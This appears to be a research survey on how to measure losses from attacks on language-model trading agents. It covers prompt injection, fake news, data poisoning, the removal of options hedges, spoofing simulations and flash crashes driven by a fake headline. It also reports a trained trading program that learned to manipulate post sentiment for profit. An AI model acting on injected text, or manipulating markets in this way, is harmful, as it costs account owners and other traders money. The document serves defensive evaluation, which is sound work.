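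The value of m depends heavily on what the clean system does next. Suppose the account owns $100,000 of a stock and the clean decision is "buy" every day, which leaves the holding unchanged. If an attack turns Tuesday's decision into "sell", the account sells at Tuesday's close and buys back at Wednesday's. Missing that day's price move loses it $1,000 if the stock rises 1% and gains it about as much if the stock falls 1%. If the later clean decisions are all "hold", the same attack keeps the account out of the stock until the next "buy", perhaps for weeks. If the account was already in cash, the false "sell" has no effect.

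The next table gives the results for an account of $100,000, averaged over attacks that aimed for "buy" and attacks that aimed for "sell".

| Attack | Success rate | Median effect of a success | Mean effect per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 97.2% | $0 | −$43 |
| Persuasive adversary | 47.6% | $0 | −$60 |
| Indirect injection | 26.9% | $0 | −$30 |
| Data poisoning | 20.5% | $0 | +$4 |
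| Objective hijacking | 15.9% | −$85 | +$40 |

Jailbreaking changed almost every decision it could, but a typical success lost no money because the account already held the position the attacker asked for. Jailbreaking also caused a smaller average loss than the persuasive adversary, which succeeded half as often. Dividing the average loss by the success rate gives a rough loss per success of $44 for jailbreaking and $126 for the persuasive adversary.

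Objective hijacking has a positive mean (+$40) but a negative median. Most of its successes that moved the account lost a little money, while a few large gains pulled the mean up. There were only about 33 successes, so removing one or two days might make the mean negative. The positive mean is not evidence that the attack is harmless, because the gain came from how prices happened to move on those days.

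All five means are small compared with the noise. Suppose half of the attempts shift the account by a typical 2% daily move, or $2,000 in either direction. With about 400 attempts, the 95% margin for the mean is roughly ±$140, which is wider than the gap between any two attacks in the table. The margin would be wider still if the calculation accounted for attempts that share the same days and prices. The backtest also leaves out trading costs. One extra $100,000 trade at a cost of 0.1% would take $100 from the account, more than the mean effect of any attack.

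An owner also can't estimate the cost of a three-month campaign by multiplying −$43 by 61 days. A false "buy" on Monday puts all the money into the stock, so another on Tuesday changes nothing. To measure the cost of a campaign, the researcher has to rerun the whole period with every attacked decision included.

### Beating buy-and-hold by staying in cash

Na and colleagues did this for four simpler teams, each with three analysts covering prices, social media and news. In the voting team, the majority decides. In the revising team, the analysts rewrite their reports after reading each other's, and a final agent combines them. In the centralised team, one agent reads all three original reports and decides. In the linear team, the reports pass along a chain. The attacks' target decision was "buy". The results are cumulative returns minus the return from buying and holding the same asset, averaged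 over the five assets.

| Team (GPT-4.1) | Clean "buy" decisions | Clean excess return (points) | With false news | With hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 11 of 305 | +12.27 | +0.27 | −0.11 |
| Revising | 37 of 305 | +6.31 | +3.10 | −0.15 |
| Centralised | 54 of 304 | +5.37 | +1.37 | +3.92 |
| Linear | 96 of 305 | +4.62 | −0.40 | +0.29 |

The voting team probably spent much of the quarter owning nothing, even though it appears to have been the best trader and to have suffered the most damage, about 12 points under either attack. Its account started in cash, "hold" left it there, and the team's clean decisions were "hold" on 293 of 305 days, "buy" on 11 and "sell" on one. If it had never bought, its return would have been zero, and an excess return of +12.27 points would mean only that the assets fell by an average of 12.27%.

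The paper doesn't report how prices moved, but the table suggests they fell. The fewer times a team chose to buy, the more it beat buy-and-hold, as we would expect if the main way to do well was to stay out of a falling market.

This would also explain why the attack brought the voting team's excess return so close to zero. After one false "buy", the account puts all its money into the asset, and it stays there because the team almost never signals "sell". The attack turned a mostly idle account into a buy-and-hold account, which is the benchmark that excess return is measured against. False news was almost as successful at making the linear team buy (41.6%) as the voting team (44.2%), but the linear team lost only 5 points, perhaps because it already owned the assets for more of the time.

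The voting team's 12 points of damage are a real loss for that period, but they don't measure lost skill, because the same false news would probably have increased the team's return in a quarter when the market rose.

Voting can protect a team when the honest analysts agree. False news meant to produce a "sell" decision changed only 0.7% of the voting team's decisions, the lowest rate of the four teams. When the target was "buy", at least one honest analyst already favoured buying on 44.6% of the days when the decision could change, and the corrupted analyst needed only one other vote for a majority. Na and colleagues had proposed a structural score that ranks voting as safest, and they acknowledge that it fails in this case.

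A campaign in *Fake News, Real Crashes* shows more plainly how the effect depends on whether the false news is good or bad. The agent traded six stocks over two months. For each stock, it had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. Compared with the clean run, repeated false good news left it an average of $1,309 per stock better off, and repeated false reports of a chief executive's arrest left it an average of $309 per stock worse off. The good news added $4,904 for the memory-chip maker Micron and an average of $590 for the other five stocks.

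The false good news still harmed the owner because it led the agent to hold larger positions than it would have chosen, which deepened the maximum drawdown by an average of 7.9 percentage points. A single false item, by contrast, raised the final value by an average of only $30 for good news and $125 for bad. The paper also notes that many agents could read the same post and trade together, but a backtest of one account can't measure the cost of that.

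### Options agents and the worst reachable loss

In all of these experiments, an attack succeeds by changing whether the agent buys, sells or holds, or how much it trades. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) studies agents that trade options, where an attacker can cause a much larger loss without changing the agent's view of the market.

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, the strike, until an expiry date. The seller receives a payment and must buy the shares at the strike if the buyer exercises that right. An agent that expects a stock to stay above $100 might sell a put with a $100 strike and buy one with a $95 strike as insurance. If it receives a net $1 a share, or $100, the most it can lose is (5 − 1) × 100 = $400, because below $95 gains on the second put fully offset further losses on the first.

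Suppose the agent reads that the insurance reduces returns, which is usually true, and leaves it out. The agent still expects the stock to stay above $100, so a success rate based on direction doesn't count this as a successful attack. But if the stock falls to zero, the agent loses (100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900.

| Stock price at expiry | Result with insurance | Result without insurance | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
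| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 | $0 |
| $97 | −$200 | −$200 | $0 |
| $90 | −$400 | −$900 | −$500 |
| $50 | −$400 | −$4,900 | −$4,500 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 | −$9,500 |

The typical, expected and worst damage are very different here. Suppose the stock has a 90% chance of finishing at $100 or more, a 9% chance of finishing at $97 and a 1% chance of finishing at $50. The typical damage is zero. The expected result falls from +$68 to +$23, so the expected damage is −$45, close to the mean cost of a jailbreaking attempt in Na and colleagues' test. The worst damage is −$4,500 in this scenario, but it would be −$9,500 if the stock could become worthless.

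A backtest could easily miss the danger. With these odds, there is a 54% chance that 61 independent trades include no crash, and the measured damage would then be zero. The attack might even look profitable, because an agent that skips the insurance saves its price. Wang and Saxena leave this saving out by keeping the $100 payment the same with or without insurance. If the insurance cost 40 cents a share, the attacked agent would earn $40 more on every trade until the crash.

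An agent can also lose money on options even when it is right about the stock's direction. An option costs more when traders expect the stock to move more. This expected movement, called implied volatility, usually falls after a scheduled event such as an earnings report. In one of the paper's examples, an agent buys a 30-day call option, a bet that the stock will rise, when implied volatility is 80%. If implied volatility then drops to 25%, the trade loses money unless the stock rises by more than 8.7%. An attacker who exaggerates the importance of the event can lead the agent to buy the option without misleading it about which way the stock will go.

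### What 26 options agents could lose

In an audit published in October 2026, Wang and Saxena scored 26 options-trading systems by the worst loss their documented design allows. The systems are eight agent interfaces run by brokers, two academic systems and 16 open-source projects. The researchers read each system's code and documentation, without running any attacks, to find which orders it can place, whether a person must approve them, and which limits apply outside the language model, where manipulated text can't override them.

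Of the 26 systems, 22 can place orders and 17 can do so without a mandatory human step. Thirteen, including six of the eight broker interfaces, can incur unlimited losses. An agent can lose an unlimited amount by selling a call on shares it doesn't own, because it has promised to deliver them at a fixed price however high the market price goes. The seller of a put can lose no more than the strike price. None of the 26 systems verifies the source of the text it reads or checks its market data against an independent feed.

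The most common safeguard is a limit on order size, which ten of the 22 systems enforce outside the model. This limit does little to reduce the loss when a hedge is missing. In the example above, a limit of ten contracts allows a maximum loss of $4,000 with the hedge and $99,000 without it. Four of the 13 systems with unbounded losses have an order-size limit. A cap on the maximum loss would stop an order with a missing hedge, but only four of the 22 systems compute the maximum loss and enforce a cap on it.

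Human approval doesn't necessarily help either. The agent products of Interactive Brokers and TradeStation require customers to approve every order, but customers can still face unbounded losses. A customer who sees a request to sell an option and collect a payment may not notice that the second half of the trade is missing. Robinhood and Alpaca prevent unbounded losses by not letting agents sell uncovered options. Their customers' losses are limited but can still be large, since an agent may have to buy shares at the strike price after the market price has collapsed.

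These counts describe designs as documented, and a running system may be safer or less safe than its documentation suggests. An undocumented safeguard counts as missing, and a documented one counts as present even if the owner has switched it off. One person scored the original set of systems, and language models helped to score those added later, with no measure of how often independent scorers would agree. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an actual loss by an autonomous options agent. The audit gives the size of a possible loss but not its probability, so it can't be used alone to calculate an expected loss.

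## Which baseline the damage is measured from

For most attacks, researchers can choose from several baselines, and the choice can change the size of the measured damage or even its sign. But when an attack removes the insurance from an options trade, the obvious baseline is the insured trade that the agent would otherwise have placed.

### Six baselines

Suppose an invented trading system returns 4% over three months while it reads false news.

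| Baseline | Return | Damage (points) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 9% | −5 | What did false news cost in this replay? |
| Same system without a news feed | 6% | −2 | Would the owner have done better without the feed? |
| Control perturbation (harmless extra stories) | 7% | −3 | How much of the loss came from the hostile content? |
| Average of ten clean runs | 8% | −4 | What did the attack cost compared with a typical run? |
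| Buy-and-hold | 10% | −6 | Did the attacked system beat simply owning the stocks? |
| Cash | 1% | +3 | Did the attacked system beat a savings account? |

Comparing an attacked system with buy-and-hold or cash measures the system's performance, not the attack's effect, because neither baseline reflects how the system behaves without an attack. The gap to buy-and-hold also depends heavily on the stock. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, reran FinMem, a language-model trading agent, on data from October 2022 to April 2023. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, it returned 19.9% on Tesla and 32.5% on Netflix. It beat buy-and-hold by 40 percentage points on Tesla, which fell, and trailed it by 11 on Netflix, which rose. The voting team that Na and colleagues tested also had an advantage over buy-and-hold in a falling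 market.

Removing the news feed does not give a neutral baseline either, because an agent may use its other data differently when it has no news. *TrustTrade* (2026) found that the combined effect of two information sources on a trading agent is not the sum of their separate effects.

### Genuine news or no news

*TradeTrap*, published in December 2025, includes a test in which the measured damage differs greatly between two of these baselines. An agent that chooses its own tools started with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 during October 2025. The researchers ran it without news, with genuine news, and with fabricated stories about selected stocks.

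| Measure | No news | Genuine news | Fake news | Damage from no-news run | Damage from genuine-news run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 7.81% | 11.59% | 5.26% | −2.55 | −6.33 |
| Sharpe ratio | 5.72 | 4.34 | 3.20 | −2.52 | −1.14 |
| Maximum drawdown | 2.33% | 4.67% | 4.92% | +2.59 | +0.25 |
| Volatility | 13.70% | 30.19% | 18.49% | +4.79 | −11.70 |
| Average largest holding | 26.07% | 43.37% | 40.63% | +14.56 | −2.74 |

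For an owner whose agent already reads the news, the attack reduced the return by 6.33 points. An owner deciding whether to connect a news feed should instead compare a loss of 2.55 points under attack with the 3.78 points that genuine news added. On these figures, connecting the feed raises the expected return as long as the chance of an attack in a given month is below 3.78 ÷ 6.33, or about 60%.

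The attack does more damage to return but less to the Sharpe ratio when measured from the genuine-news run rather than the no-news run. Genuine news alone lowered the ratio by 1.38, because it raised volatility much more than return, and falsifying the news lowered it by another 1.14. Someone who compared only the no-news and fake-news runs would attribute the whole fall of 2.52 to the attack, although more than half of it came from genuine news.

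Whether an attack appears to raise or lower volatility and concentration depends on the baseline. *TradeTrap* concludes that attacks on an agent's market information lead to high position concentration and severe drawdowns. In this test, however, the agent's holdings were more concentrated with genuine news than with fake news, and the drawdowns were almost equal. The extra risk seems to come from giving this agent any news, genuine or fake.

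### An agent without a matching clean run

*TradeTrap* also tested a second type of agent, which follows a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. This agent returned 5.83% with fake news. The paper describes that return as close to the clean baseline and takes this as a sign that the fixed sequence reduces the effect of false information.

But the paper has no run of this agent with genuine news. The agent's clean runs in the other tests returned 0.91% and 0.99%, and against those, fake news raised the return by almost 5 points. The "clean baseline" may be the first agent's 7.81%, but then the comparison mixes the effect of the attack with the difference between the two agents. Either way, the test can't show whether the second agent resisted the fake news.

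The second agent's two clean runs have similar returns but different Sharpe ratios, 2.89 and 1.92. The paper does not explain this gap of 0.97, which is more than half the 1.67 fall it attributes to an altered prompt.

The backtests also leave out fees and slippage, which would affect the attacked agent more than the clean one. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) notes that this omission would be harmless if costs affected every strategy about equally. When the *TradeTrap* researchers reversed the signals in the first agent's prompt, the agent made 391 trades instead of 47, and its return fell from 7.81% to 0.89%. Li and colleagues charged at least $0.99 an order in their reruns of FinMem. At $0.99 an order, and if each trade is one order, the attacked agent would pay about $387 in fees and the clean one about $47. The attacked agent's return would then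 be roughly −6.9% and the clean agent's +6.9%, and the damage would grow from −6.9 points to −13.7.

### Random posts as a control

A control perturbation shows the effect of a non-hostile change the same size as the attack. Sua, Dong and colleagues used one in *Contagion on the Trading Floor* in September 2026. Their system has three analysts, which read social media, company accounts and news, plus a coordinator, a risk controller and a program that places the orders. It used GPT-4o-mini to trade Apple shares during November 2021.

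The hostile attacker wrote only strongly negative posts about Apple, while the random attacker wrote positive or negative posts with equal probability. The researchers varied the attacker's share of the posts that the social-media analyst read, and averaged each result over five runs. The table shows changes from the clean run, with returns in percentage points.

| Attacker's share of posts | Random: return | Random: Sharpe | Hostile: return | Hostile: Sharpe | Hostile minus random: return |
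|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | +2.0 | +0.36 | −0.6 | +0.86 | −2.6 |
| 30% | +0.9 | +1.08 | −3.2 | −5.50 | −4.1 |
| 45% | +2.3 | +2.04 | −3.6 | −5.97 | −5.9 |
| 60% | +1.6 | +1.00 | −4.3 | −6.17 | −5.9 |
| 75% | +1.7 | +0.60 | −4.4 | −6.06 | −6.1 |

At shares of 30% and above, hostile posts lowered both measures while random posts raised them, which is fairly good evidence that the negative content mattered. The random posts, used as a control, also show roughly how far the Sharpe ratio moves without a hostile aim. At a share of 45%, they moved it about a third as much as the hostile posts did.

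The loss of return from the hostile posts is 1 to 2 points larger when measured from the control than from the clean run. The larger figure is right only if the control is neutral, and this one may not have been. With GPT-4o-mini, random posts made the analyst's forecasts more positive, and the shift grew with the number of posts. When Sua and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, random posts made the forecasts more negative, but the return still rose by 0.5 to 2.4 points. The gain therefore had little to do with the direction of the forecast shift. It could be noise, or the clean runs could have been unlucky. The paper gives averages without any measure of spread, so readers can't tell which.

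The changes in the Sharpe ratio are even harder to interpret. Sua and colleagues tested hostile posts on six system designs at five levels each, and in 17 of the 30 cases the average Sharpe ratio rose while the average return fell. The largest rise was 7.76, for TradingAgents, an existing system whose return fell by 2.1 points. Its volatility fell by 3 points, and they sensibly treat this as more cautious trading, not as a benefit of the attack. In another design the ratio rose by 5.51, although return fell by only 0.1 points and volatility by 0.6. That could happen if volatility was already very low, or if one or two of the five runs dominated the average. An annualised ratio from a single month also has a very large sampling error.

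These results all come from one stock in one month. The researchers point out that in a long market decline, a stream of negative posts can agree with the facts and have quite different effects.

Researchers who attack trained agents outside finance have used stricter controls. As its control, *SAJA* (2025) shifts every number in the agent's input randomly up or down by the full amount the attack's budget allows. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries several kinds of random noise at each budget and compares the attack with the most harmful one. These controls help separate the damage due to an attack's design from the damage random changes would cause anyway, which can be substantial. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025), random changes to the starting conditions considerably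 lowered the agents' rewards in every layout tested.

### Keeping the best backtest

A clean run can be a misleading baseline if researchers chose it for its high return. Suppose 20 versions of a trading system have no skill, and their returns are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the 20 will show a gain of about 19% on average. If an attack on that version only reshuffles its trades, its expected return drops to zero. The measured damage is then about 19 points, even though the hostile content had no effect of its own. A control perturbation that reshuffled the trades as thoroughly would also lower the return by about 19 points, which would show that the hostile content wasn't responsible for the drop.

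Published returns can be poor baselines for other reasons too. FinMem's reported return on Tesla from October 2022 to April 2023 was 61.8%. When Li and colleagues reran it on the same stock and dates, it returned 19.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with GPT-4o. The FinMem paper left out details such as the exact trading costs, so selection is only one possible cause of the gap. Suppose FinMem returned 10% under attack. That would be about 52 points below the reported return and 10 points below the GPT-4o-mini rerun, but 5 points above the GPT-4o rerun, so the attack would appear to have improved the return.

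Tests on a few famous stocks can also exaggerate the returns a system could lose in an attack. In the group's wider tests, which covered two decades and included companies that were later delisted, FinMem averaged an annual return of −0.1% on 91 randomly selected stocks, compared with 6.7% for buy-and-hold.

### Clean runs that already know the outcome

A language model may have read about the test period during training, in which case its clean return partly reflects memory. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five trading agents based on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared the middle two quarters of 2021 with the last two of 2024, when the market rose by almost the same amount (13.8% and 13.4%). In the later period, the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower. The two periods can differ in many other ways,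 so memory may not explain the whole drop. The paper also found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 could answer most questions about past prices and market events. Their average accuracy was 85% on questions such as a stock's closing price on a given day in 2022.

An agent's memory of the test period can make the measured damage too large or too small. Suppose an agent with no memory of the period would return 6% on clean data and 4% when attacked with false news. If memory raises its clean return to 16% and the false news overrides that memory, the attacked return is still 4%, and the measured damage is −12 points instead of −2. If the agent instead relies on its memory and ignores the false news, both runs return 16% and the measured damage is zero.

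The second case may be common. *Profit Mirage* removed or altered important events, replaced price histories and changed technical indicators for ten stocks in 2022 and early 2023. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. An attack test on those dates could make the agents look robust when they were mostly repeating what they had learned in training. But some of the predictions may have stayed the same for good reasons. Running the same test on dates after training would show how many.

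Sua and colleagues' test has the same risk, because GPT-4o-mini may have learned about November 2021 in training. *TradeTrap* does not name its language model, so the risk there is impossible to judge.

The simplest remedy is to test on later dates, as Na and colleagues did. Another is to hide the dates and asset names. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026) did this with futures prices, but did not check whether a model could recognise a period from the numbers alone. Hiding names is much less practical for attacks that use news, because a headline has to be about some company.

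### Identical runs with different results

Even a clean run on suitable dates gives only one of the results the system could have produced. *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) had six language models from late 2025 trade Bitcoin once a day throughout that year. Each day the model could put all its money into Bitcoin, sell everything or do nothing. The paper ran each model five times on the same data with its randomness setting at zero. The table gives approximate results for four of the models.

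| Model | Decisions shared by two runs | Cumulative returns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | +5% to −20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | +10% to −30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76% | −10% to −40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% to 48% | About 0% to almost −50% |

Two runs of GPT-5.2 made the same decision on 88% of days, but their returns could be 25 points apart. Tiny numerical differences in the computation can change a decision, and one extra "buy" keeps the whole account in Bitcoin until the next "sell". Returns would probably vary less between runs for a system that spread its money over many stocks.

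Other tests have found much smaller differences. *EvolveTrade* (2026) repeated one-month tests three times with agents based on GPT-5-mini. For two simple agents, the standard deviation of the returns was between 0.15 and 0.66 points.

Whether the damage in *TradeTrap* is larger than the noise depends on how much its agent's results vary between runs, which is unknown because the researchers ran each condition once. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between one clean and one attacked run has a 95% margin of about ±2.8 × *s*. If *s* is 0.5 points, the margin is ±1.4, and both damage figures, −2.55 and −6.33, are well outside it. If *s* is 5 points, the margin is ±14, and either figure could be noise.

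Results from newer models still vary from run to run. Bencsik and colleagues, who operate the platform they tested on, gave agents a fixed task of building a forecasting model and then staking virtual money on it over four rounds. In four of their five experiments, the returns of Claude Opus 5.5 agents given the same prompt spanned more than 10 percentage points. In separate tests of forecasting alone, they compared Opus 5.5 with three other Claude models on ten prompts. On seven of these, the choice of model explained less than half of the variation between runs.

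### What live contests can and can't show

Live contests between language models avoid the problem of models remembering past prices, since future prices can't be in their training data. Bencsik and colleagues describe two such contests. In LiveTradeBench, 21 models traded for 50 days, and high scores on general tests did not predict good trading. In Agent Market Arena, which combined four agent designs with five models, the design mattered more than the model.

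A live result is hard to use as a clean baseline, however. Zhang and colleagues object that it covers only one period and that nobody can replicate it. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) adds that researchers mostly judge trading agents by their profits over hours or days. That paper covers a much larger group of 3,505 accounts, which all used the same language model to trade their users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days in early 2026. But even that many accounts provide no clean baseline if an attack reaches all of them. To get one, a researcher would have to run clean and attacked copies of the same agent at the same time, preferably with virtual money.

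### A protocol

The following procedure deals with most of these problems:

1. Fix the system, the stocks, the dates and the trading costs before looking at any results, and choose dates after the model's training ended.
2. Run the clean system several times, with every input the attacked system will have.
3. Run the attacked system the same number of times, and let the attack affect all later decisions.
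4. Run a control with the same number of altered items, of similar length and in the same place in the feed, but with neutral or random content. Draw new content for each run.
5. Publish the result of every run, including failed ones.
6. Repeat the whole procedure for other stocks and periods.

If the clean runs average 8%, the control runs 7% and the attacked runs 3%, the total damage is −5 points. About 1 point comes from changing the input at all and 4 from the hostile content.

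The number of runs depends on how large the damage is compared with the variation between runs. For an 80% chance of detecting the damage at the 5% level, each group needs roughly

n = 16 × (standard deviation between runs ÷ damage)².

Bencsik and colleagues give a slightly more exact figure of 17 runs per group when the damage equals one standard deviation. Halving the damage quadruples the number of runs needed. If the returns of *TradeTrap*'s agent had a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, confirming a loss of 6.33 points would take about 40 runs per group, and a loss of 2.55 points about 250. If the standard deviation were only half a point, a few runs per group would be enough to confirm either loss.

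An average can hide a rare large loss, such as a crash that hits an uninsured options trade. It can also hide uneven results among agents that were not attacked. In Bencsik and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol agents returned 2.2% on average, but half of them never staked any money and so earned nothing. An attack could change that average just by changing how many agents staked money.

Researchers can show the full distribution of differences by comparing every attacked run with every clean run. With ten of each, they get 100 differences and can report the median, the worst cases and the share in which the attacked system did better. The differences are not independent, because each run appears in ten of them. All the runs also share one market history, so researchers who want to estimate the damage in other conditions have to count each new period, rather than each run, as one observation.

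## Simulated markets: losses to other traders and to prices

Replaying more periods gives a better estimate of what an attack costs a system's owner, but it can't show what the attack does to anyone else, because recorded prices don't respond to the system's orders. The results also leave out the gains of whoever traded with the system.

An agent-based market simulation replaces the recorded prices with simulated traders who each follow a rule for placing orders. Their orders set the price, and the new price affects their next orders. Researchers can therefore trace a loss from the victim to the rest of the market, although the result depends on the rules they chose for the other traders.

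### One large order in two kinds of test

Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, compared replaying recorded orders with simulating traders by placing a single large order in each. In a replay of an hour of real orders, they bought twice the number of shares on offer at the best price. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path, because the recorded orders did not react to the purchase. In a simulation with 100 simple traders, a large purchase moved the price to a new level, where it stayed. The purchase had changed how many shares the traders held, so they valued further shares differently and placed different orders.

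The simulation used pairs of runs. Each background trader received the same random numbers in both runs, but only one run included the large order, so any difference between the two price paths came from that order. Balch and colleagues don't conclude that the simulation is more realistic, since nobody can observe a real market both with and without an order. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, treats such simulations mainly as a way to generate hypotheses.

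### Transfers and net losses

A simulation of an attack can measure the victims' loss, the attacker's profit, transfers between other traders, and the loss of market efficiency. A market becomes less efficient if worthwhile trades no longer happen or if prices move away from what assets are worth.

To separate transfers from net losses, Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, use trader surplus, which is a trader's total gain from trading. For one share:

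buyer's surplus = final value − price + buyer's private value

seller's surplus = price − final value − seller's private value

The final value is what the share is worth to everyone at the end of the simulation. The private value is what one more share is worth to a particular trader on top of that. It is positive for an investor who still owns less than planned and negative for one who owns too much.

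Adding the two formulas cancels the price and the final value, leaving the buyer's private value minus the seller's. A manipulated price therefore only moves surplus between buyer and seller. Total surplus falls only if the manipulation changes which trades happen. Suppose the final value is $100, the buyer's private value is $4 and the seller's is −$2.

| | Price | Buyer's surplus | Seller's surplus | Total |
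|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | $101 | $3 | $3 | $6 |
| Manipulation raises the price | $103 | $1 | $5 | $6 |
| Manipulation makes the seller ask for $105 | No trade | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the second row, the buyer's $2 loss is the seller's gain. In the third, both traders lose $3 and nobody receives it.

### Spoofing with and without adaptation

Wang and Wellman's simulated market has 28 or 65 traders and one asset, worth about 100,000 price units. Some traders ignore the order book and estimate the asset's final value from their own imprecise observations, then set a price that leaves them a random margin. Others learn from the order book, using recently accepted and rejected orders to estimate the chance that an order at each price will trade, and choose the price with the highest expected surplus.

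The spoofer keeps an order for 200 units just below the highest bid and moves it whenever that bid changes. Everyone else trades one unit at a time, and the spoofer reacts instantly, so the fake order never executes. It still makes demand look strong, which leads the learning traders to offer and accept higher prices.

In a longer study with the same title, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) ran 20,000 pairs of simulations for each setting, with every trader's strategy fixed. With 28 traders, the spoofer lowered the learning traders' combined surplus by 184 on average and raised that of the other traders by 19. With 65 traders, the changes were −238 and +40. The net losses, 165 and 198, are 0.9% and 0.5% of the greatest possible surplus from trading. The spoofer made no trades in this test, so it received none of the lost surplus. The losses arose because worthwhile trades didn't happen or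 the wrong traders made them.

To test whether spoofing is profitable, Wang and Wellman used a trader who buys one unit cheaply, waits, and sells it at a higher price. In the smaller market, this trader earned 206.1 on average when spoofing during the wait and 201.8 when simply waiting. In the larger market, it earned 50.5 and 46.3. Spoofing therefore added only about 4 to the average profit in each market. In the smaller market, counting the spoofer's whole profit as the gain from spoofing would overstate that gain almost fifty times.

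These comparisons assume that traders keep using the order book even when it misleads them. Real traders would probably change strategy if spoofing continued. A researcher could also get almost any result by choosing the initial mix of strategies. For example, a spoofer has no effect if nobody learns from the order book.

Both studies therefore also compare equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no trader can do better by switching to another available strategy while the others keep theirs. The researchers simulated many mixes of eleven strategies and searched for equilibria, first without the spoofer and then with it. The second baseline is thus a market whose traders have adapted to honest conditions, and the attacked market is one whose traders have adapted to spoofing. The table covers four of the 18 markets. "Shocks" are changes in the asset's value, and "noise" is the error in traders'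 observations of it.

| Market | Surplus without spoofer | Surplus with spoofer | Share of learning traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 traders, small shocks, high noise | 18,265 | 18,125 | 100% → 87% |
| 28 traders, medium shocks, low noise | 17,947 or 16,693 | 16,774 | 58% or 0% → 0% |
| 65 traders, large shocks, high noise | 42,981 | 43,143 | 89% → 71% |
| 65 traders, large shocks, medium noise | 42,383 or 42,144 | 40,091 | 37% or 32% → 0% |

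In the first market, the loss of 140 is close to the average loss when strategies are fixed. In the last market, the loss exceeds 2,000 because traders stop learning from the order book altogether, and the whole market loses the benefit of better-informed orders. The increase in the third market is within the simulation's margin of error.

The second market has two equilibria without the spoofer, so the damage is either −1,173 or +81, depending on which one is the baseline. The search may also have missed some equilibria. To make the calculation feasible, the researchers approximated the 28 traders with four players and the 65 with five. Adding a strategy to the eleven could also change any of the results.

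Comparing equilibria can also show whether a defence saves traders more than it costs them. In one market with 64 traders, the traders' surplus was about 42,090 when nobody could spoof and 41,770 when one trader could. When one trader could spoof but the exchange hid the best buying and selling prices, the surplus was between 41,890 and 42,030, so the defence recovered part of the loss. In a market with larger shocks, hiding the prices cost the traders more than it saved.

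### When the attacker's own orders execute

A spoofer whose fake orders never execute has few costs. Miot tested an attacker whose orders can execute, in a simulated order book with 40 investors and one market maker. A market maker offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the gap between the two prices. The simulated one raised its prices when the book held more buy orders than sell orders and lowered them when it held fewer.

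The attacker couldn't see that rule. It trained its own model to predict the next price move from the order book, calculated which small changes would mislead the model, and placed one-lot orders to imitate those changes. As a control, Miot used a trader who placed the same kind of orders at random.

The market maker earned 177,000 on average with neither the random trader nor the attacker present, about 126,000 with the random trader and about 119,000 with the attacker. The random trader therefore reduced its earnings by about 51,000, and the attacker reduced them by only about 7,000 more.

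The attacker also lost about 50,000. The 40 investors' average loss shrank from 4,000 to 2,000, a combined gain of about 80,000. Most of what the market maker and the attacker lost therefore went to the investors, and rounding could account for the rest. Although the attack harmed its target, Miot notes that making it profitable would need more work.

The harm in Miot's simulation may be larger than it would be in a real market, because the market maker shifts both of its prices by 10% as soon as buy orders outnumber sell orders, however small the difference. A few tiny orders can therefore have a large effect.

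Manipulating text can be more profitable, because a post ties up no capital. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) trained a trading program by trial and error and let it choose the tone of posts on a simulated social network. A second trader bought or sold according to the tone of recent posts. The program learned to manipulate the tone, though it was rewarded only for the change in its portfolio's value. Ren and colleagues put the resulting increase in profit at about 50%. Most of the other orders came from historical Nasdaq data and couldn't respond to the posts, so the market was only partly interactive.

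### One fake headline and 400 agents

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (September 2026), Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which hundreds of language-model agents hold the same stock. The simulation is part of FARSIGHT, their framework for rating the safeguards of trading agents.

They first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. Each model received 108 market descriptions three times each and managed a position of 300 shares. The descriptions varied the stock, its price change over the last five minutes, and whether the position was new or had lost 3%. Half included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities.

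DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. They nearly always sold the whole position. Without the report, Luna never traded. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if the position was already losing money, while Gemini more often bought after a fall.

The simulated agents then bought and sold with these measured probabilities. Each managed 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds, at staggered times. The stock's true value stayed at $100 throughout the simulated hour. Every second, the price changed by

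λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise,

where λ started at $0.0004 per share and could rise fivefold in turbulent trading. "Value traders" bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100, and sold at the same rate above it.

The fake headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a flash crash, defined here as a fall of at least 5%, in 2% of runs. The rate was 30% with 150 agents and 92% with 200. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run for all three models, and the deepest fall averaged about 9.6%.

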